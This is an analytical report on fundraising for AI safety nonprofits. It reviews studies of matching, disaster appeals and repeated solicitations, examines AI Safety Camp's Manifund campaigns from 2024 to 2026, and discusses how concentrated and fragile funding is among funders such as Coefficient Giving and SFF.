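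How much this matters depends on the group's situation. A program with two weeks of runway may survive on gifts that donors bring forward from December, although its December income will then be lower. Substitution also matters less to the field when a gift would otherwise have gone to a cancer charity than when it would have gone to another AI safety group, because the money is new to AI safety.

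### Giving after disaster appeals

To separate these cases, *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records from the Charities Aid Foundation, which runs accounts that people in the UK use to donate. The records cover 107,559 people and 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money jointly for thirteen large relief charities, launched six national appeals. The paper compares giving in the 20 weeks after each launch with giving at other times, allowing for seasonal patterns.

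In the first five weeks of appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), donations to DEC and its members were almost five times their normal level. They were still 54% above normal in the next five weeks, then returned to normal without dropping below it. The appeals therefore do not seem to have brought forward money the relief charities would have received anyway.

Donations to all other charities also rose by 10% in the first five weeks, then fell below normal, leaving them unchanged over the full 20 weeks. People had brought forward their gifts to charities that were not running an appeal. Total giving was almost 7% higher over the 20 weeks. If all the disaster money had come out of other charities' income, that income would have fallen by 4.5%, and the data rule this out.

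Health charities were an exception, with donations about 5% lower over the 20 weeks. Two large annual telethons also increased total giving, and other charities did not lose money afterwards. The version Scharf and colleagues published in 2022 reports the same main pattern for disaster appeals. But some events only shift donations between charities. Health scares do not raise overall giving the way disaster appeals do, according to the University of Bristol's *Why We Give to Charities and When*.

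This finding may not apply to AI safety groups. Scharf and colleagues counted DEC and its thirteen members as one recipient, so their main results would not show money moving from Oxfam to the British Red Cross. Two AI safety research groups are much more like those two charities than like a relief charity and a cancer charity. Disaster appeals also have a sudden new need to publicize and free national television coverage, both of which a group trying to renew its budget lacks.

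Donors cannot take money back out of these accounts, so some of the extra giving may have come from balances that would have reached a charity eventually. But donations returned to the same level after each appeal, so donors had not simply emptied their accounts.

### What happens after a match ends

A match could also increase giving this year but reduce it next year. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, tested this at the University of Zurich. Students there choose each semester whether to give 7 francs to a loan fund for students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. For one semester, the university offered 600 randomly chosen students an extra 3 or 6 francs from an anonymous donor if they gave to both funds. Meier followed 532 of them, and 10,847 students who got no offer, for three more semesters.

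The share of students giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matched group and fell by 2.7 points in the other group. In the next semester, the share who gave nothing was 4.1 points higher in the matched group than in the other group, although the difference was only marginally significant. The gap narrowed after that.

Overall, the match probably made little difference to how much of their own money students gave. Over the four semesters, the matched group gave an average of 0.23 francs less per semester than the others, but it had already given 0.17 francs less before the match. When Meier compared each student's donations with their earlier ones, the effect on the average donation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The clearest lasting change was that more students gave nothing.

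Time-shifting does not explain the drop well. Students who had always given the full 12 francs could not give more during the match, so they had no extra giving to offset later. Yet in the next semester they gave an average of 10.6 francs, compared with 11.1 for similar students never offered a match. Meier suggests several possible reasons, including that students took the offer as a sign that few others were giving, but could not test which was right.

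These sums are tiny and capped, and Meier notes that donors who can give more might respond better. Meier also considers a match a good strategy for a single project, or for a charity that can offer one every time. Most AI safety groups need money every year but cannot count on a match each time. For MIRI, for example, the number of new donors who give again without a match would be a better test of its 2025 campaign than the total raised that December.

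### What the reviews add

The most recent meta-analysis of matches and rebates does not settle whether the money they raise is new. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. It measured donations and excluded papers that looked only at whether donors came back. Of the 28 studies in those papers, 17 took place in a laboratory or online, and 15 had participants give away windfall money. Someone who gives away $10 that an experimenter has just handed them has little reason to cut their other donations.

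The average price elasticity was 2.44 for matches and 0.73 for rebates, which return part of the gift to the donor. The method exaggerates how much more of their own money people give when gifts are matched. Where a paper did not report an elasticity, Clochard and colleagues divided the percentage rise in money delivered by the percentage fall in price. A 1:1 match halves the price, so if donors keep giving the same amount, the money delivered doubles and the elasticity is 2, not 1. By that formula, an elasticity of 2.44 means that donors offered a 1:1 match give only about 11% more of their own money. Clochard and colleagues also found signs that journals favor papers with large effects, and correcting for this reduced the overall average.

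Other reviewers have doubts about the research as a whole. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a July 2026 preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues. Of the papers they could check automatically, 46% contained a statistical error, and in 13% the error changed whether a result was significant. Of these more serious errors, 70% favored the paper's own hypothesis. Fewer than 1% of publications repeated an earlier study, and about 60% of those reached the same conclusion as the original.

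The techniques that held up best include asking people directly, lowering the price of giving, and giving donors a better chance of pushing a campaign over its target. Public recognition did not reliably help, and thank-you gifts reduced giving among existing donors. However, *Supplementary File 1. Internal and external validity assessment for included reviews*, which accompanies a review of reviews by Saeri and colleagues, gives the evidence for each technique its lowest grade, with some exceptions. That grade means the true effect probably differs markedly from the estimate.

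### Asking the same people again

Charities usually ask past donors for money because many will give again. *Once and Done* (Kamdar, Levitt and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of an offer to stop asking, made by Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft surgery in poor countries. Smile Train sent five rounds of mailings to more than 800,000 people in 2008 and 2009. Half received one of the charity's usual letters. The other half received envelopes promising that Smile Train would never ask again if they made one gift now. Their reply form let them choose no more letters, two a year, or regular mail.

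| | Usual letter | "Once and done" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 415,138 | 415,226 |
| Share who gave | 0.34% | 0.66% |
| First gifts | $71,566 | $152,928 |
| Share of donors who gave again | 44% | 28% |
| Later gifts | $107,043 | $107,855 |
| Total | $178,609 | $260,783 |

The offer raised 46% more in total. Only 38% of its donors asked for no more letters, and it drew so many more donors at the start that later gifts came to almost the same amount in both groups.

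The advantage might shrink over time, since donors who responded to the usual letter were more likely to give again. The working paper does not state how long the researchers tracked later gifts. In one of the five rounds, the usual letter had already raised slightly more in total ($32,574 versus $31,233). The two kinds of mailing also differed in envelope size and pictures in some rounds, though the first response to the offer was much stronger in all five.

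Kamdar and colleagues think the best explanation is that people rewarded the charity for giving up its right to ask again, but that this goodwill did not last beyond the first gift. Some donors probably also wanted the letters to stop, since Smile Train sent potential donors an average of fourteen a year. In one round, the usual letter also let donors opt out of future mail, and 19% of those who gave in response did so.

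An email reminder has a similar hidden cost. It can bring in extra gifts and also prompt people to unsubscribe, so a charity has to count both:

net gain = extra gifts now − later gifts lost from people who unsubscribe

For example, a reminder to 200 past donors might bring in two gifts of $2,000 each. If it also drives away one donor who would have given $2,000 a year for the next three years, the group loses a net $2,000. It loses more if one of the two gifts would have arrived in December anyway.

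### Announcing possible closure every year

None of these studies tests an appeal in which a charity warns that it may close, or the effect of repeating that warning the next year, so they offer only indirect evidence on both.

The DEC results show that a series of urgent appeals can keep raising new money, since the pattern was broadly similar across all six appeals from 2009 to 2013. But each appeal was for a different disaster, while a group that warns of closure every year keeps asking people to solve the same problem. Some donors to its first appeal may have thought they were paying for a single rescue. Smile Train's results suggest that this belief can attract gifts, but a group that returns with the same emergency a year later may lose those donors' goodwill.

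Repeated warnings also become less believable, even when they are all true. Suppose a donor thinks a group's first warning is equally likely to be real or exaggerated. If it is real, the group closes whenever an appeal fails, and each appeal has a 60% chance of success. If it is exaggerated, the group always survives, because a large funder rescues it or it finds costs to cut. Once the group has survived one appeal, the donor should think there is a 38% chance that its warnings are real. That chance falls to 26% after two appeals and 18% after three. The donor then has much less reason to think that their own gift will decide whether the group survives.

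This calculation assumes that the donor knows only that the group survived. A group can do better by publishing how much each appeal raised, whether a large funder stepped in at the end, and what it had to cut. Donors who see that an appeal barely reached its minimum have no reason to treat the group's survival as a sign of exaggeration. If the group expects to need the same amount every year, it should say so in the first appeal, even if a one-time rescue would raise more.

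### Few donors and large gifts

Most of the field experiments involved strangers or past customers who gave less than $150. The people in the Charities Aid Foundation's records are somewhat more like AI safety donors. Just over half were in the top tenth of UK donors, and they gave an average of £1,478 a year, though their median gift was only £25.

The nearest comparison is *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List, 2015), an experiment with people able to make large gifts to a university's capital campaign. Like AI safety donors, these people may know the organization they support and have a personal tie to it. But graduates are unlikely to switch from their old university to a rival because it sends a better letter. AI safety donors can easily move their money between groups with similar aims, so substitution is probably a bigger problem among them. A donor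 who has set aside $30,000 a year for AI safety may give to one group after a persuasive appeal in June, then give less to others in December.

A famous funder's name should also matter less to donors who do their own research. The effect of personal requests probably carries over better to these donors, but an organizer who asks the same acquaintances every year risks more than one who mails strangers. A group with 40 donors who each give $5,000 a year loses $15,000 a year if three of them get annoyed by the requests and stop giving.

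Small groups cannot easily run their own experiments. Suppose a group sends two versions of an appeal to 200 past donors each, and 30% respond to the first. About 44% would have to respond to the second for the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Comparing the amounts raised would be even harder, since one very large gift could decide the result.

An organization with few donors can feasibly ask each of them what they would otherwise have done with the money. In PauseAI US's Manifund campaign, one conversation with the largest donor could have covered 90% of the total. Donors may not know the answer, or may give a flattering one. More specific questions would help, such as which other groups they considered and whether they had already planned their giving for the year. The organization could then check a year later whether they gave again.

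## AI Safety Camp's fundraisers from 2024 to 2026

AI Safety Camp, a small part-time online training program, has used almost all of these devices, and Manifund publishes nearly every gift to the camp. Participants work in small teams for about three months on a research or policy project. Each team has a research lead, who proposes the project and does not have to be an established scientist. The ninth edition, in early 2024, had 130 participants on 26 projects.

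The camp's organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran that edition without pay. Some of the camp's earlier grants had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. According to Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it, and stopped a year of salary for three staff. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on participant stipends.

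### The tenth edition: a minimum and a warning

In December 2023, the organizers started a campaign on Manifund with a $28,000 minimum, below which Manifund would not collect any pledges. A month later, five donors had pledged $7,000. The organizers then published an appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, warning that without funding they would have to move on to other work, and that restarting the program afterwards would be hard.

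The campaign was still short of its minimum as the deadline approached, so the organizers asked Manifund for two more weeks. Manifund agreed, and the total then passed the minimum. Ellen's Manifund transaction record shows $48,257 from 17 gifts at the first withdrawal, and about $65,500 by late 2024.

The $28,000 minimum was less than half of the organizers' cheapest budget for a camp, $58,000, which covered $2,000 for software and four months' pay for two people. Linsefors said Ellen had probably set the minimum lower in the hope of raising the rest elsewhere. If they had raised exactly $28,000, the organizers would have attempted something like a camp, and Linsefors would probably have quit afterwards. Donors could therefore have ended up paying for a much weaker program, although the refund promise protected them from paying for nothing at all.

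An early donor, Isaak Freeman, described his gift on Manifund as a "seed grant" made without in-depth evaluation. In Vesterlund's model, such a gift should not convince anyone that the camp is good, because the donor has not checked its quality. In Andreoni's model, it can still help because it leaves less for others to raise.

Two gifts of $15,000 each made up 62% of the first $48,257. Both probably came after the warning, since the first five pledges were so small. Together they exceeded the minimum, but if all 17 gifts arrived before the deadline, the campaign would have reached it even without any one gift. Donors could not have known this in January, when the campaign was $21,000 short.

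The camp spent $189,000 on the tenth edition, including $110,000 on salaries for three organizers and $76,000 on stipends. The Manifund campaign covered about a third of that. Around mid-2024, Ellen reported that the organizers had found money for salaries and back pay, but did not name the source. The January donors may still have saved the camp, because their money arrived first and gave the organizers time to look for more.

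### The eleventh edition: four targets

The next campaign began in December 2024. Ellen set out four targets in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The last column below shows the extra money each target required, divided by the number of extra projects it would allow.

| Total raised | What the camp would do | Extra cost per extra project |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support 10 projects, without a full program | $1,500 |
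| $40,000 | Run the eleventh edition with 25 projects | about $1,700 |
| $70,000 | Hire a third organizer and host 35 projects | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | Pay stipends and host 40 projects | $46,000 |

The lower targets relied on about $21,000 left over from earlier editions. The camp could pay its two organizers $18,000 each if it raised $15,000 more, or $30,500 each if it raised $40,000 more.

Stipends account for the jump to $300,000. The camp offered $1,500 to each research lead and $1,000 to each team member, plus a 9% administrative fee. For 40 leads and 150 team members, that comes to about $229,000. The last figure in the table makes stipends look worse than they are, since people on all 40 projects would receive them. But Linsefors, answering a reader's question, calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of its value.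 The camp therefore put them last. Some participants found them useful. Chris Leong, a former project lead, wrote that the stipend made it easier to concentrate on the work.

By January 21, 2025, the campaign had raised $6,000 of the $15,000 minimum it needed by February 1. That day, Ellen (2025) appealed for help again in *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. The $6,000 was 40% of the minimum but only 2% of the $300,000 goal displayed on Manifund. One reader suspected that the large goal discouraged people, who might overlook the minimum and assume their gift would make no difference.

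Seventeen gifts of $30 to $4,000 then added up to $7,980. A gift of $12,020 brought the total to exactly $20,000, and a gift of $20,000 brought it to exactly $40,000, the price of a full edition. Someone seems to have worked out what the campaign still needed, like the donors who completed campaigns in the study by Argo and colleagues. The record does not show whether the two gifts came from one person or from two people who had agreed to share the cost.

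Either large gift alone would have passed the $15,000 minimum. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example with two streetlights, a large donor is tempted to give less and settle for the first light, but here the large donors paid for the second target too, possibly because the 15 additional projects cost little more per project than the first 10. The third target cost more per project, and later gifts added only $5,185.

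The minimum also reassured one donor who had a doubt about the camp's quality. Jason, who pledged $500, wanted to know why other donors were not more enthusiastic. He was willing to pledge anyway because Manifund would collect his money only if others offered about 30 times as much, and that much support would make their lack of enthusiasm less of a concern. In threshold models, a refund usually protects donors against paying for an incomplete project, but it also protected Jason against being the camp's only supporter.

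The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. The organizers had accepted 29 projects for it, four more than they had promised for $40,000.

### The twelfth edition: a match

By then SFF had pledged to match donations to the camp 1:1, up to $110,000. On its first donation page for the match, AI Safety Camp told donors that SFF would keep any unmatched money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. Donors need to know this to judge what a match is worth. Three donors gave a total of $20,000 through that page.

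In January 2026, the camp opened a Manifund campaign for the remaining $90,000 of the match, with a minimum of $20,000. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* gave a budget of up to $180,000, the total if the campaign raised $90,000 and the match doubled it. The first $126,000 would pay for basic operations, and the rest would pay for runway and perhaps another organizer.

The campaign had no pledges on January 24. One donor then gave $40,000, and four others gave $290 between them. With the earlier $20,000, the two pages raised $60,290, or 55% of the amount SFF had offered to match. Unless the camp raised more through other channels, almost $50,000 of the match went unclaimed when it expired on March 31. Small donors therefore had little reason to fear that others would use up the match without them, yet hardly any gave. The procedure may have put some of them off, since even to have a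 $50 gift matched, a donor had to email the camp a receipt and agree to let SFF get in touch.

The table shows all the gifts that Manifund recorded for the three campaigns up to November 2026, including those made after a campaign's deadline.

| Edition | Minimum | Gifts above $10,000 | All other gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | $28,000 | 2, worth $30,000 | 33, worth $38,463 | $68,463 |
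| Eleventh | $15,000 | 2, worth $32,020 | 23, worth $13,165 | $45,185 |
| Twelfth | $20,000 | 1, worth $40,000 | 4, worth $290 | $40,290 |

Five of the 65 gifts provided two-thirds of the money. The smaller gifts fell by about two-thirds after the first campaign and almost disappeared in the third. This decline would fit donors tiring of repeated appeals, and one reader had told the organizers in 2025 that they could announce the last camp only so many times. But the third campaign did not warn of closure, and some of its donors gave on the other page.

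In November 2026, the camp still had $13,021 in its Manifund account.

### What a new researcher costs

The January 2024 appeal also included an estimate that the camp produces one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spends. The estimate came from *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) by Arb Research, a consultancy that the organizers had paid $10,000. Arb's two directors had attended the camp, so they left the investigation to a colleague, Sam Holton.

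Holton looked up 101 people from three online editions. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have moved into safety anyway. Without them, eight people (7.9%) had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Arb turned this into a range of 5% to 10% and calculated

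cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)

With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000, the cost is $6,000 at the higher share and $12,000 at the lower one. With a budget of $300,000, the costs are $30,000 and $60,000, respectively. The published range, $12,000 to $30,000, uses the two middle figures.

Those two figures combine the small budget with the low share and the large budget with the high share, so the range depends on a better-funded camp converting twice as many people. This is hard to reconcile with Linsefors's view of stipends, which make up most of the difference between the budgets. At the $189,000 the camp spent on its tenth edition, the same formula gives between $18,900 and $37,800.

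A survey gave a less favorable lower bound. Only 24 former participants answered, about a tenth of the total, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in their move into the field. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not answer, it was pivotal for 1.6% of participants, and a new researcher costs between $37,500 and $187,500. Arb trusted the career records more because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys.

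Arb did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work. The estimate also leaves out participants' unpaid time and the cost of employing researchers afterwards, which Arb put at roughly $80,000 a year for those funded by grants. Other omissions may make the camp look worse than it is. Ryan Kidd of MATS pointed out that such programs also speed up careers that would have begun anyway and develop people who can lead research.

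Even with an accurate average, a donor would not know what the next gift would fund. The first $40,000 of the eleventh campaign paid for a camp, while most of the money above $70,000 would have gone to stipends.

### Why some funders declined

Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions. In a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he wrote that he was unexcited by almost all the proposed projects and their leads, and found the leads markedly weaker than in past years. He considered funding only the few good teams, but they were too small a part of the program. Arb's estimate does not counter this objection, because it is based on earlier editions that Habryka also thought well of.

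The organizers gave a similar account on the campaign page for the tenth edition, but added that one evaluator had handled their applications to both the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. They said this person had been too busy to look closely and had guessed that most of the projects would not be of much interest. Two refusals that depend on the same person's opinion should worry other donors less than two independent ones. A commenter who had decided against supporting the camp also agreed that, with so few funders, whether an organization got grants was only weak evidence of its quality.

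Other readers questioned what the camp added now that MATS and similar programs existed. One noted that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, and expected the best applicants to go elsewhere. Linsefors replied that MATS turns away many people worth training, and that the camp can take more of them because it does not need famous mentors. The list of papers also left out work participants did after the camp, when they had learned more.

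Some disagreement was about projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. There were about five of these in each of 2024 and 2025, and about five times as many others. Ellen, who coordinates them, believes AI far more capable than people cannot be kept under control. Linsefors thinks making it safe is probably possible but needs more time. Manifund's Austin Chen gave $1,000 to the eleventh campaign but was reluctant to give much more, partly because he found the idea of a pause polarizing. He also wondered why Linsefors was leaving. Linsefors answered that the main reasons were being tired of organizing and wanting to do other things.

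A reader of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* suggested letting donors pay for only the kinds of project they liked. Ellen objected that this could divide the organizers, who spent more than half their time on work for the whole camp. The camp tried it later that year anyway. Donors earmarked $15,000 of the $20,000 that came in through the first page for the SFF match for stop and pause projects, the work that put off some other funders.

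Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also turned the camp down. Ellen thought the camp did not fit the funder's programs, which favored universities and highly selective courses. Ellen was also unwilling to change the camp's research topics to please a funder, and had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build advanced AI, which Ellen admitted had not helped. The head of the team that evaluated the camp later wrote that the organizers' involvement in protests had played no part in the decision, but that does not settle whether the criticism did.

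In 2024, SFF gave the camp a $30,000 speculation grant but no main grant. One person involved called themselves a "big believer" in the project. The general explanation was that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and less money to distribute. A year later, SFF offered to match $110,000.

### Why the case cannot separate the devices

The tenth campaign combined a minimum, a refund promise, a warning of closure, a new impact estimate and an extended deadline within a few weeks. Any of these, or a private conversation unrelated to the campaign's design, could have brought in the two $15,000 gifts. To measure the effect of the warning, the camp would have had to send it to some potential donors and not to others.

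Comparing the three campaigns does not show how much fundraising design mattered. The twelfth had a match and the tenth did not, but by then the camp had also lost Linsefors as an organizer, dropped its warning and already asked many of the same people twice. The gifts also vary too much in size. In the opera experiment, announcing a lead gift raised donations by 66%, one of the larger effects in this research. A 66% increase in the smaller gifts to the eleventh campaign would have added about $8,700, less than either of the two large gifts that completed it.

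## How dependence on a few funders makes an organization fragile

AI Safety Camp depended on a handful of large gifts, and many larger AI safety groups depend on one or two foundations. A foundation can endanger such a group by changing its plans or deciding late, even if it thinks the group's work is good.

### Signs of a vulnerable nonprofit

In 1991, the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed identifying financially vulnerable nonprofits by four signs in their accounts. They called a nonprofit vulnerable if a shock, such as losing a major donor, would probably force it to cut its services immediately.

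| Sign | Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Thin reserves | Net assets relative to the size of the budget | The organization cannot pay its staff while it looks for new money |
| Few sources of income | Concentration index | Losing one source removes much of the budget |
| Low surplus | (Income − spending) ÷ income | A small fall in income causes a deficit |
| Low administrative costs | Share of spending that goes to administration | The organization has little to cut except its programs |

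By this measure, low overhead is a sign of vulnerability, although donors often praise charities for it. A funder that caps indirect costs, as Coefficient Giving typically does on restricted grants, can therefore make the recipient more vulnerable.

Tests of Tuckman and Chang's four measures have had mixed results. *Financial vulnerability among arts organizations* (Hager, 2001) found that they helped predict closure among some kinds of arts groups but not others. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability in the Nonprofit Sector* (Keating and colleagues, 2005) compared them with two models designed to predict corporate bankruptcy. One of the corporate models did better, but none of the three was effective at predicting financial distress, even in combination. *Nonprofit Financial Vulnerability* found the opposite ranking for performing arts organizations, where Tuckman and Chang's measures beat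 the corporate models and a shortened version did better still. Arts groups can also sell tickets, so these results may not apply to groups funded entirely by grants. The four measures are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

The concentration index is

concentration index = sum of the squares of each source's share of income

On the Herfindahl index of revenue concentration, a group with a single source of revenue scores 1, and a group with four equal sources scores 0.25. Researchers often calculate the index from tax returns, which separate donations from fees and investment income but do not show how much came from each donor. A group funded entirely by donations therefore scores 1 whether it has one donor or a thousand.

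Counting each funder separately makes more sense for AI safety groups. MIRI raised $16.3 million between its December 2025 campaign and early 2026, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz. That gives a concentration score of about 0.42, roughly the same as if two or three donors had given equal amounts.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's funder bulletin of November 1, 2026 lists what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they are expected to give in 2026. The last two columns show each funder's share of the expected total and whether it takes general applications.

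| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13.5% | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% | no |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% | no |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million | 5% | no |
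| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 3.5% | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2% | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 2% | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 1% | no |
| BlueDot | about $0 | $11 million | 0.6% | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | $10 million | 0.5% | yes |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | 0.4% | yes |
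| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | 0.2% | yes |

Total funding rises from about $566 million to $1,852 million, while Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. The concentration index for the field as a whole falls from 0.54 to 0.33, which is equivalent to going from about two equal funders to about three.

These figures are rough, and some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes grants of its own. Some of the 2026 estimates could also be too high. Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, published its $200 million target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it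 had not published a list of them by November. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

SFF's figures also include causes other than AI. About $29 million of the $34.33 million SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

A group without contacts at the large foundations can apply for much less than the total. The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving takes applications for some kinds of work, including training programs, but usually finds its grants through its own research.

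Counting funding organizations also understates how much of the money comes from the same people. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 Moskovitz provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in SFF's main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's billion dollars raises the share only from 54% to 56%.

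The overlap matters more to groups that turn to SFF and Lightcone Commons because Coefficient Giving will not fund them. Jaan Tallinn provided $34.10 million of SFF's round and offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons if others gave as much. On these figures, Moskovitz and Tallinn supply about $78 million of the $109 million expected from the two programs. Moskovitz relies on different evaluators in these programs, so a group that Coefficient Giving has turned down may still get some of his money. But if Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety, all three sources would shrink at once.

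Coefficient Giving has been looking for donors other than Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from such donors, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That figure covers all the causes it supports, from global health to farm animal welfare.

### Ruled-out topics and closing funds

By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work. An evaluator in SFF's 2024 round guessed that the affected groups could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. SFF responded by distributing $19.86 million instead of the planned $5 million to $15 million, but this did not fill all the gaps.

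Good Ventures often supplied about 80% of the income of the groups it funded. If a group with a $1 million budget loses an $800,000 grant, its other donors have to give five times as much as before to replace it. They would need to do so before the group runs out of money, and many of them may have assumed that Good Ventures would keep funding the group.

A funder can also end a program even if it still values the work. In 2026, Coefficient Giving closed a call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time starting new organizations. But when it stopped taking applications for career development grants in September, it handed the program to BlueDot along with a grant to support it.

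The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) shrank for some time before it closed. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000, many of them to individuals and new projects that larger funders rarely considered. Through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total, but in 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million. A group that relied on it would have been in financial trouble long before the fund announced its closure in August 2026.

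The LTFF closed because its managers, who mostly worked on it part-time, wanted to do other things and had found it hard to make unusual grants through the charity that hosted the fund. Money for AI safety had not run out. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest was for starting the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head and makes similar early-stage grants. But by November it was warning applicants on its application form to expect longer waits than usual, and none of its grants had appeared in the public database.

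Some expected money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. That seems not to have happened, according to Manifund, and the plan is no longer on the fund's website.

### SFF's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it plans. It expected to give between $14 million and $28 million in its 2026 main round, and it recommended $63.13 million for 114 organizations. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the results of 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024, and none fell below SFF's lowest estimate. But a larger round does not help a particular applicant plan its budget.

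SFF's extra money in 2026 was also spread very unevenly across its three tracks of evaluators. The Freedom track directed $31.22 million, though SFF had expected it to direct $2 million to $4 million. The Main track directed $13.49 million, near the low end of its $10 million to $20 million estimate. An applicant whose supporters were all in the Main track would have gained nothing from the larger round.

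Ethan Ashkie heads Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF. On September 9, near the end of applicants' five-month wait for results, Ashkie wrote that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and "delays in grant decisions". Ashkie also wrote that SFC had not gone ahead with some grants the evaluators recommended.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC can refuse to arrange a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. SFC asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. These opinions were not binding, although SFC at first wrongly told evaluators that the organizations could approve or veto grants. Five of the nine chose not to be named, and SFC keeps each organization's opinions private. An applicant could therefore lose a grant partly because of criticism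 from a group that competes with it for money, without learning what the criticism was or who made it.

SFF could withdraw a recommendation even after publishing it. It did so on October 3, three days after the announcement, because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a post by one of the round's evaluators, argues that the process pays too little attention to when applicants will run out of money. The evaluators' software did not highlight this information, and nobody was responsible for following a group from one year to the next. Early in the round, evaluators had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. An SFC staff member replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, and that SFF had approved more than $8 million of faster speculation grants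 in April and May. Those grants may have covered the most urgent cases, but a group must still plan the rest of its year around a sum it cannot predict.

Other funders run late too. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, was due to decide in summer 2026 on two calls for AI safety research. The head of the program left in July, and by November the foundation had not announced any recipients.

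### Refusals without reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives feedback only to the groups it recommends. Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals. These policies save the funders time, but a rejected group cannot tell whether to improve its plan, ask for less or look for a funder with different interests.

Why a group is short of money also matters to other donors. In a comment, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gave four possible reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving considers good can still lack money. The group may be deliberately looking for other funders because their money is harder to get. Extra money may do some good there, but less than it would do elsewhere in Coefficient Giving's portfolio of options. The group may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient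 Giving cannot investigate every such claim every few months. Or the group may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has had time to consider.

A donor who sees only the gap cannot tell these cases apart. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which explanation applied to each applicant. This would help SFF avoid displacing money that was already on its way, but it would also spread Coefficient Giving's opinions to another funder.

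### What a second funder is worth

Suppose a group has two funders, each with an 80% chance of renewing its grant, and can survive if either one renews. If the decisions are independent, the chance that both refuse is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the group has a 96% chance of surviving the year. If the decisions are perfectly linked, both funders renew or both refuse, so the group's chance is 80%, the same as with a single funder.

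In general,

chance of survival = 1 − [(1 − p)² + r × p × (1 − p)]

where p is each funder's chance of renewing and r is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 for independent to 1 for perfectly linked. The table also shows the chance of surviving five yearly renewals in a row, if one year's result does not affect the next.

| Correlation between the two funders | Survives one year | Survives five years |
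|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 53% |
| 1 | 80% | 33% |

An independent source can be valuable even if it is unreliable. Suppose the group replaces its second foundation with small donors who together have only a 50% chance of covering the budget, but whose decisions are independent of the first foundation's. The group then has a 90% chance of surviving the year, slightly better than with two 80% funders whose decisions have a correlation of 0.5.

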